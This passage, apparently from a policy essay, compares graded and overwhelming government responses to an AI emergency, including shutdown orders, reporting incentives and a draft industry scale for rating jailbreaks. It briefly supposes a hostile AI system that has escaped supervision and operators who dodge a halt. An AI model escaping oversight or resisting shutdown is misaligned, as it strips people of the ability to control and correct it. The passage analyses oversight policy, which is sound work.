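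Overwhelming force in a financial panic is meant to be both early and large, but acting early against a hostile AI system may let officials keep the response small. Gruetzemacher describes a short period when a system has escaped supervision but still depends on computers that people can identify. Disconnecting those computers might be enough if officials act in time, whereas a week later they might have to disrupt whole networks.

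The case for graded steps gets stronger as people depend more on AI. If hospitals, payment systems and suppliers all use the same model, withdrawing it suddenly could hurt people who had nothing to do with the original danger. Governments can reduce that harm beforehand by making sure essential services have alternatives and food and medicine can still reach people. Gruetzemacher adds that leaders who know society can survive a shutdown will be more willing to order one when they need it. The same preparation therefore helps both those who favor graded steps and those who favor overwhelming force.

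Repeated false alarms could also make force less effective. If foreign governments and companies conclude that Washington may cut them off without warning, they may switch to models that American orders don't cover. Operators at home may look for ways to delay or avoid a halt. Summers argued that small steps that fail use up a government's credibility. Unnecessary large steps could do the same in an AI emergency, though we can't judge how quickly from one order that lasted less than three weeks.

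The expected response also affects whether people report problems. The June order followed a report from researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's main investors and suppliers. If a company expects that reporting a minor finding will get a partner's product pulled from the market, it may hesitate to report it, just as banks avoided borrowing from the Fed for fear of looking weak.

After the order, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for jailbreaks. The draft scale rates a jailbreak by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easy it is to use and how easy it is for others to find. Such a scale would help officials match their response to the danger, if companies and governments both accepted the scores. The Treasury backed the American stress tests of 2009 with a promise of capital, which suggests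 that the scale would also need a commitment about what follows a given score. An AI developer might report a flaw sooner if it knew it would get time to repair the model unless serious harm was imminent.
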